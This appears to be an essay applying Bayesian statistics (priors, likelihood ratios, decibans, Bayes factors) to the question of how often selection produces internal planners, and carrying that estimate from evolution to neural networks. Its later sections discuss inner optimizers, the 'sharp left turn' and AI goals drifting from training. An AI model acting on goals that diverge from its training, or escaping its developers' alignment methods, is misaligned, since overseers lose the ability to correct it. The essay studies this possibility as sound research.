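The Haldane prior is the limit of Beta(k, k) as k shrinks to zero. According to *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020), the physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that it is the least informative prior. Yet after one success, the estimated rate is (1 + k)/(1 + 2k), which approaches 1 as k shrinks, so a single observation is enough for the prior to imply that later trials are certain to succeed.

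The 2020 paper argues for the Jeffreys prior. With this prior, people reach the same conclusions whether they work with the rate θ or the odds, θ/(1 − θ). A uniform prior lacks this property, which is why "uniform in λ" and "uniform in 1/λ" gave such different results about life. The Jeffreys prior also puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. The paper treats this as reasonable because life is probably either very rare or very common, and a rate near one half would need fine-tuning.

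The most recent part of this debate concerns telescope surveys that look for gases produced by living things. Non-living processes can produce the same gases, sometimes in ways that nobody has thought of yet. Kipping (2026), in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, considers astronomers who claim no knowledge of either how common life is or how often something else produces the same signal. Even if every planet in a survey tested positive, the explanation might be a non-living source that is present everywhere.

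Kipping considered a survey in which every planet tests positive for life, and calculated how many planets it would need for that result to be ten times as probable if some planets had life as it would be if none did. With uniform priors on both unknowns, the answer is 12,366. With Jeffreys priors, it is about 44 trillion. Kipping noticed that both choices make a large number of positive results more probable in advance, and designed a third prior that makes every number equally probable. With that prior, the survey would need about 67 trillion planets, whereas one with the proposed Habitable Worlds Observatory might cover 25.

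These priors all express ignorance in some reasonable sense, but the survey sizes they require differ by a factor of more than five billion. Kipping prefers to call such priors "diffuse", because every prior informs the result to some extent. Stronger assumptions would make the search easier. If astronomers could rule out imitators that appear on more than 90 percent of planets, 14 positive results would be enough. A limit of 99.9 percent would require 461, and 99.99 percent would require 2,165. Kipping doubts that anyone could justify one of these limits over another.

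The evidence on animal planning has the same structure. A raven that saves a tool may be planning, but learned values could produce the same behavior. Kipping works around this problem by dividing the planets into two groups that differ in how common life is but not in how often something else produces the same signal. A large difference between the groups is then evidence of life. With uniform priors and 24 planets, 40 of the 169 possible outcomes would be strong evidence. Researchers could similarly give the same planning tests to animals from variable and from stable environments. However, animals from variable environments may also be better learners, in which case learning would be mistaken for planning more often in that group.

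No prior is neutral, so a prior has to be based on an argument or on evidence about similar cases. Zabell takes much the same view of indifference, holding that possibilities are equally probable when we judge them to be so. The evolution experiments described earlier give a rough idea of how widely rates can vary, from none of 50 populations to nearly every one, depending on the trait and on what selection favored.

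This doesn't look like Anna's prior, under which fewer than 1 in 100 draws would give a rate above 5 percent. But researchers tend to study traits that they have seen evolve or have some hope of seeing evolve, so such experiments leave out a great many traits that almost never evolve. A prior that puts much of its probability near zero but leaves a real chance of high rates, such as Ben's or the log-uniform one, seems the most reasonable. With such a prior, the estimated rate would be about 50 percent if humans were a fair draw and the only trial.

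### How far a second case would move the estimate

An estimate of 50 percent can rest on a great deal of evidence or hardly any. Someone who starts with a log-uniform prior and sees one success gives the next trial a 50 percent chance of success. Someone who starts with a uniform prior and sees 500 successes in 1,000 trials gives it the same chance. One more success would raise the first estimate to 67 percent, and one failure would lower it to 33 percent. Either result would move the second estimate by about 0.05 percentage points.

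The variance formula also applies to a second success, with the posterior after the first success as the prior. The table shows the effect of a second trial under each of the main priors.

| Prior | Before any trial | After one success | If a second trial succeeds | If a second trial fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's, Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Ben's, Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 1% | 50% | 67% | 34% |
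| Log-uniform, from one in a million | 7% | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Uniform | 50% | 67% | 75% | 50% |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 75% | 83% | 50% |
| Haldane's, with half on a law | 75% | 89% | 94% | 50% |

Anna's estimate is the only stable one, but its stability comes from her prior, which works as if she had already seen about a hundred trials, nearly all failures. If she has no such evidence, the stability gives little reason to trust her estimate. Haldane's 89 percent looks the most impressive but is the most fragile, because a single failure would refute the law and lower the estimate by 39 percentage points. With a uniform prior, a single failure would return the estimate to 50 percent, its value before the human case.

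Spiegel and Turner make the same comparison for life. They calculated what we could infer from finding that life had also arisen independently on Mars. We had to find life on our own planet but not on a second one, so this discovery wouldn't need to be discounted for that selection effect. At a rate of one origin per trillion years, life's early start on Earth is about a fifteenth as probable as at a very high rate. In their model, the chance that life would also have arisen on Mars in the time available is only about one in 2,000 at that low rate. An independent origin on Mars would therefore be much stronger evidence against low rates than life's early start on Earth.

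Among animals, cuttlefish and octopuses come closest to being a case independent of our own, because they are so distantly related to us. If good experiments showed that cuttlefish compare possible futures, they would be a second success at the planning threshold, and a more independent one than crows.

Failures would change the estimate just as easily. If baboons and *Paranthropus* count as independent failed trials of selection for general competence, the log-uniform estimate for open-ended planners falls from 50 to 25 percent. With ten such failures, it would be 8 percent.

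## Comparing hypotheses with likelihood ratios

One success can change an estimated rate a lot or hardly at all, depending on the prior. We can reduce this dependence by asking only how strongly the human case favours one rate over another.

Suppose one biologist thinks that selection for general competence produces an internal planner 90 percent of the time, and another thinks it does so 10 percent of the time. They pick a lineage at random from those that underwent such selection, and find a planner. This result was nine times as probable on the first biologist's view as on the second's. They can agree on this likelihood ratio even if they disagree about which view was more plausible beforehand.

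The general principle is the philosopher Ian Hacking's law of likelihood. As *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) paraphrases it, data support one hypothesis over another whenever the likelihood ratio between them exceeds 1. The statistician Richard Royall, in *Statistical Evidence* (1997), also used the size of the ratio to measure how strong the support is. To make the ratios easier to interpret, Royall imagined an urn that holds either only white balls or equal numbers of white and black. Each white ball drawn and replaced doubles the ratio in favour of "only white". A ratio of 8 is therefore as strong as the evidence from drawing three white balls in a row, and a ratio of 32 is as strong as the evidence from drawing five.

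By this measure, the human case favours a rate of 0.9 over 0.1 slightly more strongly than three white balls would favour "only white". But if the second biologist had proposed 0.45, the ratio would be 0.9/0.45 = 2, the same as for a single white ball.

The law says nothing about which hypothesis to believe. For that we need the odds form of Bayes' theorem:

$$\text{posterior odds}=\text{likelihood ratio}\times\text{prior odds}.$$

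Someone who starts with odds of 1 to 9 (a 10 percent probability) on the higher rate moves to even odds after a likelihood ratio of 9. Someone who starts at 1 to 999 moves to 1 to 111, which is still a probability below 1 percent.

### Turing's unit of evidence

Alan Turing used these ratios to break codes during the Second World War. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, recalls the method from his time as Turing's main statistical assistant. Multiplying long strings of ratios was inconvenient, so Turing took logarithms and added them. The logarithm of the ratio is called the weight of evidence, a name the philosopher Charles Peirce had used in 1878. Turing's unit was the deciban, after the town of Banbury, where a printer produced the sheets on which the codebreakers recorded their scores. In decibans, the weight of evidence E for hypothesis H₁ over H₂ is

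$$W=10\log_{10}\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}.$$

One deciban corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 5/4. I. J. Good thought this was about the smallest change in evidence that people can detect intuitively. A randomly drawn success provides about 9.5 decibans of evidence for a success rate of 0.9 over a rate of 0.1, and about 3 decibans for 0.9 over 0.45.

Good's later survey, *Weight of Evidence*, gives an example with two dice. One is fair and the other is loaded so that it lands on six a third of the time. A six is twice as probable with the loaded die, so each six adds 3 decibans in favour of the loaded die. Any other number has a probability of 2/3 with the loaded die and 5/6 with the fair one, a ratio of 4/5, which subtracts 1 deciban. A gambler could keep a running score by adding 3 for every six and subtracting 1 for every other roll.

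This addition works because the throws are independent under either hypothesis, but facts about a single lineage usually aren't independent. Humans plan, speak and make complicated tools, and it would be a mistake to count these as three successes and multiply three 9s to get 729. A species that plans as humans do probably has language, whether selection produces planners often or rarely, so once we have counted the planning, the language adds almost nothing. The correct likelihood ratio for a second piece of evidence compares how probable it is under each hypothesis, given the first piece.

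### The most that one success can show

One success favours θ₁ over θ₀ by a factor of θ₁/θ₀. Since no rate can exceed 1,

$$\frac{\theta_1}{\theta_0}\le\frac{1}{\theta_0}.$$

However the rival hypothesis is chosen, one success can't count against a rate of θ₀ by more than a factor of 1/θ₀.

Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, offer a scale for judging such ratios. They consider a ratio between 1 and 3 not worth more than a bare mention, 3 to 20 positive evidence, 20 to 150 strong evidence, and above 150 very strong evidence. The table applies their labels to the largest ratio that one success can give.

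| Rate the success counts against (θ₀) | Largest possible ratio | Weight in decibans | Kass and Raftery's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.5 | Bare mention |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | Bare mention |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | Positive |
| 0.01 | 100 | 20 | Strong |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 30 | Very strong |
| One in a million | 1,000,000 | 60 | Very strong |

A single randomly drawn success can therefore be strong evidence against "almost never", but it can barely distinguish "usually" from "half the time". It can reach Kass and Raftery's threshold for strong evidence only against a hypothesis that puts the success rate below 5 percent. This matters for the frequency claim because people who doubt that selection often produces planners might still think it does so a third of the time. One success can count against that view by a factor of at most 3.

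More successes would help, but slowly. It takes five independent successes in a row to favour a success rate of 0.9 over one of 0.45 by a factor of more than 20. A failure can be much more informative when one of the rates is close to 1. A single failure favours 0.5 over 0.99 by a factor of 50, because it has a 50 percent chance at the lower rate and a 1 percent chance at the higher one.

The labels are only conventions. Kass and Raftery adapted theirs from an earlier scale by Harold Jeffreys, on which evidence is already strong at 10 and decisive above 100. They also mention an argument that forensic evidence alone should settle a criminal case only if it brings the odds of guilt to at least 1,000 to 1. Hacking came to doubt that a given ratio represents the same strength of evidence in every application. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* accepts this objection but argues that statisticians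 can address it by calibrating the ratio. For the human case, the labels matter less than the ceiling of 1/θ₀, which is the same on any scale.

The likelihood ratio is always highest for a hypothesis that makes the result certain. After a single head, for instance, it is highest for a coin that always lands heads. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, imagines someone who tosses a fair-looking coin 100 times and records the frequency of heads. A hypothesis that combines this exact frequency with the claim that most of the moon is made of green cheese gives the record a probability of 1. Its ratio over "the coin is fair" can be very large, yet the tosses don't make it more credible. Howson concludes that we therefore need priors. Similarly, "selection for general competence always produces a planner" has the highest possible likelihood after one success, and would have it even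 if the hypothesis were absurd.

A single observation can still be informative. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (Ting, 2026) compares a fair die with three others that increasingly favour low numbers, giving each a starting probability of 25 percent. After one throw, a six, the probability is 39 percent for the fair die and 12 percent for the most biased one. Two more throws, a one and a four, change these to 31 and 17 percent. The first throw shifted the probabilities in a sensible direction, but the next two reversed about half of the shift.

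### Hypotheses that cover a range of rates

People are more likely to say that selection "usually" or "almost never" produces inner optimizers than to defend an exact rate such as 0.9. "Usually" and "almost never" each cover many rates, so the likelihood of either hypothesis is the average of the likelihoods at those rates, weighted by a prior. Statisticians call the ratio of two such likelihoods a Bayes factor.

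Suppose "usually" means any rate above one half, with all such rates equally probable. The average probability of one success is then 0.75. If "almost never" means any rate below 1 percent, again with all rates equally probable, the average is 0.005 and the Bayes factor is 150. If we instead give equal probability to each factor of ten between one in a million and one in a hundred, the average falls to about 0.0011 and the Bayes factor rises to about 690. The Bayes factor therefore depends on a prior over the rates within each hypothesis, though not on the prior probabilities of the hypotheses themselves. The Bayes factor is much smaller when the hypotheses are closer together. Comparing "usually" with "less than half the time", with all rates equally probable within each, gives a Bayes factor of only 3.

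"Never" is the extreme case. Kipping and Wright (2023), in *Deconstructing Alien Hunting*, calculate what a single observation can show about whether a phenomenon occurs at all. Under one of their hypotheses, it occurs in some unknown fraction of cases, with every fraction equally probable. Under the other, it never occurs. They also allow for mistakes. Let t be the chance that the test detects the phenomenon when it is present, and c the background chance that something else produces a positive result. After one test, the Bayes factor in favour of "sometimes" is

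$$K=\begin{cases}1+\dfrac{t}{2}\left(\dfrac{1}{c}-1\right)&\text{if the result is positive,}\\[2ex]1-\dfrac{t}{2}&\text{if it is negative.}\end{cases}$$

A perfect test has t = 1 and c = 0. One positive result then gives an infinite Bayes factor, because it couldn't have happened if the phenomenon never occurred. One negative result gives a Bayes factor of only 1/2, because the phenomenon might be absent from that case but occur in others. It would take nine negative results in a row to favour "never" by a factor of 10.

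The infinite likelihood ratio restates the existence proof that selection sometimes produces inner optimizers. It doesn't support a high rate over a low one, because "sometimes" includes a rate of one in a billion. Humans come close to a perfect test of whether this ever happens, because hardly anyone suspects that they only appear to plan.

The evidence on other animals is further from perfect. Suppose that a tool-saving test detects 90 percent of planners, but that learned values would lead an animal to pass it half the time. A pass then gives a Bayes factor of 1.45 in favour of some animals of that kind being planners. If learning would produce a pass nine times out of ten, the factor is only 1.05, or about a fifth of a deciban. Lind's simulations suggest that the original raven experiments may have had this problem. A pass on a stricter test, which learners pass only one time in ten,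 would give a factor of about 5, so the crow experiment with several valuable tools was worth doing even though only four birds reached the test.

Kipping and Wright identify a limit that better experiments can't remove. To reach odds of 10 to 1 that a signal comes from aliens, we must already put the chance that some undiscovered natural process could explain it below one in eleven. Reaching similar odds that ravens plan requires being about as confident that no unknown, simpler mechanism could explain their behavior.

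### Three descriptions of the same planner

Even with an undisputed planner, the ratio depends on how the observer came across it. One of Turing's results helps to explain this. He noticed that the average factor in favour of a wrong hypothesis is exactly 1. If the true rate is 0.1, a randomly drawn lineage turns out to be a planner one time in ten, and then wrongly favours 0.9 by a factor of 9. The other nine times, it favours 0.1 by the same factor. The average is

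$$0.1\times 9+0.9\times\tfrac{1}{9}=1.$$

Large misleading ratios are therefore possible but rare. More generally, if the true rate is θ₀, one success can favor a wrong rate over the true one by a factor of up to 1/θ₀, but a success occurs only with probability θ₀. Misleading ratios are no longer guaranteed to be rare if we pick a lineage after seeing that it succeeded.

This example assumes 100 independent lineages that all underwent selection for general competence, though the real number is unknown. It compares two possible rates at which such lineages produce planners, 0.9 and 0.01. We learn that there is a planner among them. The table shows three ways to describe this observation.

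| What we learned | Probability if θ = 0.9 | Probability if θ = 0.01 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lineage picked at random is a planner | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 in favour of 0.9 |
| At least one of the 100 is a planner | Almost exactly 1 | 0.63 | 1.6 in favour of 0.9 |
| Exactly one of the 100 is a planner | About 10⁻⁹⁷ | 0.37 | About 4 × 10⁹⁶ in favour of 0.01 |

The middle row uses the formula for at least one success in N attempts, which appeared earlier in the argument between Mayr and Sagan:

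$$\frac{1-(1-0.9)^{100}}{1-(1-0.01)^{100}}\approx\frac{1}{0.634}\approx 1.6.$$

For the last row, one lineage has to succeed and the other 99 have to fail, so the ratio of the higher rate to the lower one is

$$\frac{100\times0.9\times0.1^{99}}{100\times0.01\times0.99^{99}}.$$

At a rate of 0.9, we would expect about 90 planners, and finding only one would be close to impossible. The comparison is lopsided partly because 0.01 is the rate that best fits one planner in 100. But a rate of 0.1 also fits badly, since finding one in 100 is about 1,250 times as likely at a rate of 0.01.

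Someone who uses the human case as an example normally chose it because it succeeded. If octopuses had become the planet's planners instead of apes, the example would presumably be octopuses. An example chosen this way shows only that at least one lineage produced a planner. With 100 lineages, the evidence for a rate of 0.9 over 0.01 therefore falls from the 20 decibans a random draw would give to about 2. For 0.9 over 0.1, it falls from 9.5 decibans to practically nothing, because at least one success is almost certain at either rate. Similarly, a television interview with a lottery winner is excellent evidence about the odds if the producers picked a ticket holder at random, but poor evidence if they went looking for a winner.

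The ratio shrinks as the number of lineages to choose from grows. With only one lineage, "at least one" and "a random one" are the same, so the ratio is still 90. With ten, it is about 10. With 1,000, it is so close to 1 that the example is useless for comparing these two rates, though it can still be evidence against much lower ones. With 100 lineages and a rate of one in a million, the chance of at least one planner is only about one in 10,000, so even an example that someone went looking for is strong evidence against a rate that low.

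Observers are subject to a version of this selection even if they never look for an example, because they would find themselves in a successful lineage at almost any success rate. How to correct for this is disputed. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) describe several rival rules and defend one that Radford Neal briefly suggested in 2006.

### What known failures do to the ratio

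"Exactly one" is a much stronger claim than "at least one", because it requires knowing that all the other lineages failed. Nobody knows this about planning for a future need. Crows, apes and several other groups may have evolved this ability, so we can safely say only that at least one lineage did.

For open-ended planning, we observe close to exactly one success, depending on whether Neanderthals count separately. Citing what Yudkowsky calls "the only case we know about" can therefore weaken an argument that selection often produces general planners, because if the other lineages were real trials, their failures are evidence against a high rate.

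A few failures can cancel the evidence from one success. A randomly drawn success favours a rate of 0.9 over a rate of 0.01 by a factor of 90. Each failure has a probability of 0.1 at the higher rate and 0.99 at the lower one, so it divides the ratio by 9.9. The ratio is about 9 after one failure and about 0.9 after two, which very slightly favours the lower rate. The more modest claim that selection produces planners half the time starts with a ratio of 50 over a rate of 0.01, and it takes six failures to bring that ratio below 1.

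Suppose we count humans, baboons and *Paranthropus* as independent trials, and only humans as a success. The hypothesis that selection produces open-ended planners at a rate of 0.9 then fits the results no better than a rate of 0.01. If baboons and *Paranthropus* weren't trials of selection for general competence, only the human trial is left, and the likelihood ratio goes back to 90. The ratio avoids some of the trouble with priors, but it still depends on which cases we count as trials.

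### Counting the human case twice

People have always known that humans plan, so someone who says today that there is a 50 percent chance that selection usually produces planners has probably already taken human evolution into account. If so, they would count the same evidence twice by updating on the evolution analogy.

The error from counting the human case twice is easy to calculate with rates of 0.9 and 0.1. If humans were a random draw, a person who would give the higher rate a probability of 10 percent without the human case should give it 50 percent with it. Counting humans a second time raises the probability to 90 percent without any new evidence.

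The history of the idea creates a real risk of counting human evolution twice as evidence. Hubinger and colleagues mention that earlier work called inner optimizers "optimization daemons", a term that came out of discussions about humans and evolution. They wanted to replace it partly because it suggested something humanlike. If thinking about humans led people to the hypothesis, the human case probably also influenced how plausible they found it. They can hardly then present human evolution as separate confirmation.

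Philosophers know a related puzzle as the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Mercury's orbit slowly rotates, and astronomers knew long before Einstein that Newton's theory left part of this rotation unexplained. General relativity accounts for it almost perfectly, and physicists regard this as one of the best early pieces of evidence for the theory. But by 1915 the rotation was already certain. If evidence E has a probability of 1, its probability given any hypothesis H that we take seriously is also 1, and Bayes' theorem gives

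$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}=\frac{1\times P(H)}{1}=P(H).$$

On this calculation, a fact that everyone knows can't support any hypothesis. In *Problem of Old Evidence*, Demski describes the worry as updating again on something we updated on long ago.

In a well-known reply, Daniel Garber argues that Einstein did learn something new in 1915, namely that his theory implied the rotation. Howson rejects this because it treats a logical discovery as the evidence, whereas physicists think Mercury's behaviour itself supports the theory. He instead calculates the likelihoods from background knowledge that excludes the evidence. Astronomers had measured the unexplained part of the rotation at about 45 arcseconds per century, give or take 5, and Einstein's theory predicted 43. The measurement was therefore almost certain if general relativity was true and extremely improbable if the older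 theory was. The ratio between those two probabilities is enormous, and it does not depend on when astronomers made the measurement.

Howson's reply works well for the likelihoods in the human case. If the rate is 0.9, a randomly drawn lineage has a 90 percent chance of being a planner, whether or not we already know about humans. So the likelihood ratio of 9 is as valid for old evidence as for new.

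The prior is the difficult part. Howson points out that Einstein didn't use Mercury to construct his theory, so physicists could judge the theory's simplicity and unity separately and then add Mercury's orbit as evidence. To do the same for planners, we would need to assign each rate a probability without considering humans at all. We could try to base these probabilities on how much energy brains use, how much search helps in varied environments, and how often other complex traits evolve in experiments. But Hubinger and colleagues knew about humans when they wrote their toy model of when search is useful, and we know about them when we judge whether the model is convincing. I doubt anyone can remove this influence entirely.

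To avoid the worst of the error, someone can build a prior, as far as possible, from considerations that don't involve humans, and then multiply by the likelihood ratio once. Or they can keep their present opinion and treat the human case as already counted, which means multiplying by 1. Good advises people who weigh evidence in court to imagine that it had arrived in a different order. Here that would mean imagining a biologist from another planet who has studied every animal on Earth except humans, and estimating how likely that biologist would consider it that selection usually produces planners. If that estimate is lower than our present one, the difference is roughly what we have already added for humans.

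## Applying the estimate to neural networks trained by gradient descent

Every estimate so far has been of how often natural selection produces inner optimizers. To estimate the same rate for gradient descent, we also have to decide how much of the evidence from evolution carries over, and people who agree entirely about evolution can still disagree about that.

### A simple model of transfer

Suppose that, with probability r, evolution and network training share a single rate θ, so that a lineage selected for general competence and a network trained for it are equally likely to produce an internal planner. With probability 1 − r, the two rates are independent. If each rate has a uniform prior, the estimated probability that a network produces an internal planner starts at 1/2.

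Now evolution produces one planner. If the rates are the same, the estimate for networks moves to 2/3, just as it does for evolution. If they are independent, it stays at 1/2. The success leaves r itself unchanged, because evolution had an even chance of producing a planner in both cases. The new estimate is therefore

$$r\cdot\frac{2}{3}+(1-r)\cdot\frac{1}{2}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{r}{6}.$$

With r = 1 this gives 67 percent, and with r = 0.25 it gives 54 percent. For other priors, the estimate rises r times as much as it would for evolution. The table shows the estimate for networks after one evolutionary success.

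| Prior for each rate | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 54% | 58% | 67% |
| Log-uniform, from one in a million | 7% | 18% | 29% | 50% |
| Anna's, Beta(1, 99) | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% |

Weak transfer barely raises the estimate under the uniform prior, mainly because the estimate starts so high. With the log-uniform prior, an r of only 0.25 more than doubles it.

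It may seem odd to assume that the rates are either identical or unrelated, but the formula doesn't depend on it. Write θ_E for evolution's rate and θ_N for the rate in networks. However the two are related, the estimate for networks after one evolutionary success is

$$\frac{E[\theta_N\theta_E]}{E[\theta_E]}=E[\theta_N]+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_N,\theta_E)}{E[\theta_E]}.$$

In the simple model, r is the correlation between the two rates, because their covariance is r times the variance. Someone who thinks the rates are similar but not equal can replace r with the correlation they expect between the rates and, with uniform priors, get the same answer. Evidence can carry over even if the rates are certain to differ. If training produced planners exactly half as often as evolution does, one evolutionary success would still raise the estimate for networks from 25 to 33 percent.

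More evidence about evolution would be of limited help. With uniform priors and r = 0.25, even proof that evolution always produces planners would raise the estimate for networks to only 62.5 percent. More evolutionary cases alone can't change r, because both hypotheses predict the same things about evolution, so we also have to look at networks. If a randomly chosen network turned out to be a planner, r would rise from 0.25 to about 0.31, and if it didn't, r would fall to about 0.18.

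### Sound waves as evidence about black holes

Philosophers of physics have debated a similar problem. In the 1970s, Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should emit radiation, but the radiation from known black holes would be far too faint to detect. William Unruh pointed out in 1981 that sound in a moving fluid can obey equations of the same form. Sound can't escape upstream from a region where the fluid flows faster than sound travels, and such a region, called a "dumb hole", should emit a sonic version of Hawking's radiation. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported detecting this effect in an ultracold gas. People disagree about whether his result is evidence about black holes.

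Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, argue that such experiments can be. Their model contains a statement X on which both systems depend: that physics at extremely high frequencies, where the usual equations may fail, makes no significant difference to the radiation. If X is true, the standard model of black holes is more likely to be adequate (call this M), and so is the model of the fluid. A successful experiment E supports the fluid model, which supports X, which in turn supports M. If x is the prior probability of X, the increase is

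$$P(M\mid E)-P(M)=\frac{x(1-x)}{P(E)}\,\bigl[P(M\mid X)-P(M\mid\neg X)\bigr]\,\bigl[P(E\mid X)-P(E\mid\neg X)\bigr].$$

Suppose X has a 60 percent chance of being true. M has a 90 percent chance of being true if X is true and a 30 percent chance if it isn't, and the experiment has an 80 percent chance of succeeding if X is true and a 40 percent chance if it isn't. One success then raises the probability of M from 66 to 75 percent. Successes in other materials would raise it further, but never above 90 percent, the probability of M if X were certain. The estimate for networks has the same kind of upper limit.

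The increase is zero if x is 0 or 1, because the experiment can't change anyone's mind about X. It is also zero if nothing connects the two systems except the form of their equations, which could be a coincidence. Dardashti and colleagues require a "universality argument", a reason to think the differences between the systems don't matter. Unruh and Ralf Schützhold had supplied one for Hawking radiation by calculating that the high-frequency details have almost no effect under certain conditions.

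Like the matching equations, the fact that evolution and gradient descent are both optimizers is not by itself a reason to put r above zero. The closest thing to a universality argument for planners is the toy model by Hubinger and colleagues, which involves neither genes nor gradients. If humans plan because their ancestors faced such varied situations, the same reason could apply to networks. But the resources needed to build a searcher, and the chance of reaching one by small improvements, may depend a great deal on the optimizer.

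Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, object that this kind of reasoning begs the question. They accept that the experiments can show how anything that fits current black hole theory would behave. But physicists wanted to find out whether real black holes fit the theory, and anyone who links X to M has already assumed that they might. Crowther and colleagues find it absurd that enough laboratory work could make us ever more confident about black holes without observing one. They compare it to observing thousands of conscious humans to learn whether the population of China, as a single system, is conscious. Someone who doubts that consciousness depends only on a system's organisation would say that the observations don't address the question.

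In the transfer model, this is an objection to assuming that r is above zero. Crowther and colleagues are right that the analogue can't establish the link, just as evolutionary successes can't change r. But someone who has other reasons to give the link some probability should still count the evidence to that extent. Evans and Thébault (2019) make a related reply in *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge*, arguing that the critics accept other inductive inferences and so can't rule out supporting this one from several directions. Nappo and Cangiotti (2022), in *What is so special about analogue simulations?*, think that the experiments provide confirmation in the same way as ordinary analogies between physical systems.

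The inference from evolution to networks is easier to check than the one from fluids to black holes, because researchers can examine networks directly. Crowther and colleagues themselves allow that a model can provide confirmation when researchers can test it against its target. But Dardashti and colleagues defend analogue experiments partly because they produce new evidence, and evolution is a worse case in this respect because everyone already knew that humans plan.

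### Evolution and the learning process

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that evolution is the wrong thing to compare with training. Evolution adjusted genes rather than adjusting anyone's values directly. Genes specify how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, and each person's values then develop through experience. According to Pope, a person's learning process, reward system and environment "screen off" evolution, meaning that someone who knew all three couldn't predict the person's values any better by also studying how the species evolved.

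Gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters directly, much as learning adjusts the connections in a brain, so Pope compares training with the learning a person does in a lifetime. This comparison also offers more data, since billions of people have learned from experience but humans evolved only once. Researchers can experiment on learning today, whereas they can only guess at the pressures on our ancestors. Pope adds that evolution could not have made people value genetic fitness, because no ancestral human had the concept, and so people did not differ in how much they valued it in ways that selection could act on.

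All of this concerns goals, because Pope was asking how a system's values relate to the criterion that shaped it. The screening-off argument has less force against the frequency claim. Someone who knows exactly what went into a cake learns nothing more about its taste from knowing who chose the recipe, but a good cake is still evidence that the cook tends to choose good recipes. Similarly, a human who plans is evidence about how often evolution produces learning processes that lead to planning.

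Pope's argument raises the question of which part of AI development corresponds to evolution. If evolution's product was a learning process, its closest counterpart may be researchers' search for better architectures and training methods, while gradient descent corresponds to learning within a lifetime. Nearly everyone learns to plan, so on this comparison learning produces planners close to 100 percent of the time. But people all have much the same kind of brain, and evolution may have built much of the machinery for planning into it. The high rate shows that one design learns to plan very reliably, but it doesn't show how many other designs would. Someone who accepts Pope's comparison could therefore find the evolutionary case for mismatched goals much weaker and still expect planners to be common.

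### Why Pope's 4 percent is not r

Pope also estimated how much each source of evidence should shape our views about learned values. He gave about 60 percent of the weight to human learning, about 4 percent to evolution, and about 36 percent to everything else, including economics, microbial ecology, politics, game theory and current results in machine learning. He later added that he had shifted a lot of weight towards the machine-learning results after learning more about deep learning theory.

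Pope's figure of 4 percent does not justify setting r to 0.04, which would move the estimate for networks from 50 percent to only 50.7 percent. The figure is about values rather than the existence of planners. It is also a share of the total evidence, so it depends on how much other evidence there is. Suppose someone tosses a coin once outdoors and 24 times indoors. The outdoor toss supplies 4 percent of the evidence about the coin, but r is 1 because the coin is the same. Without the indoor tosses, the outdoor toss would supply all of the evidence, and r would still be 1. A low weight for evolution is therefore compatible with almost any r, as long as there is plenty of other evidence.

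### The dispute over a sharp left turn

Pope later extended his argument to the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly grow and spread to many domains while the methods that kept it aligned stop working. People who expect this often cite how quickly humans overtook everything evolution had produced before.

Pope attributes the jump in human capabilities to culture. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, but human culture preserves some of it. By his rough estimate, a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of what the brain learned, it would accumulate knowledge about 100,000 times faster than genes do. AI developers don't discard nearly everything a system has learned before each small improvement to its design, so Pope sees no similar gain available to AI from preserving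 lost learning. He concludes that the human jump is no reason to expect one in AI.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from reference classes, because the mechanisms nearly always differ somewhere. He imagines a history in which civilization developed steadily over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. He argues that our actual history must be evidence, because it would be crazy to expect the same things of AI if we had seen that other history instead.

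Pope answered that culture made the human jump almost certain, whether or not optimizers in general tend to produce such jumps, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. He considers the alternative history nearly impossible and said seeing it would break almost all his models of how optimization works. Mowshowitz granted that if the jump was that inevitable, people should discuss the mechanisms instead of citing evolution. But he thinks most people wouldn't have found those mechanisms obvious without the human example.

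Pope is right that the likelihood ratio should decide the matter, but he applies it to a jump in abilities and to whether goals survive the jump. His explanation starts from brains that already learn very well and doesn't say why evolution produced them, so the existence of human planners could still be evidence of a general tendency. Mowshowitz's test is hard to apply here because a history without open-ended planners would have nobody in it to draw a conclusion. The test does work for simpler planning, since we would have less reason to expect selection to produce foresight in networks if no animal except humans showed any sign of it.

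### MacAskill's criticism of the analogy

The philosopher William MacAskill criticised the evolution analogy in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He thinks it is fine for showing that a system may not pursue what it was trained for once its circumstances change, but a bad guide to how hard alignment is. Evolution had no aim of producing creatures that would maximise their fitness in new environments, while developers are trying to build systems that still pursue the intended goals in new environments. Developers can also test a system in many environments, shape it in finer detail and look inside it. And they can train against a general desire for power or replication, which evolution selected for.

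Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, replied that MacAskill had misread the argument. He said the book uses evolution only to show that the link between training and preferences is complicated and poorly understood, even within one training run. Several of the differences MacAskill lists involve people inspecting the results and intervening, which Gillen considers part of the wider development process. In his view, the book's case for extreme difficulty needs further premises, such as that some problems will appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built other AIs. A commenter answered that very few readers would think the book meant training in such a narrow sense.

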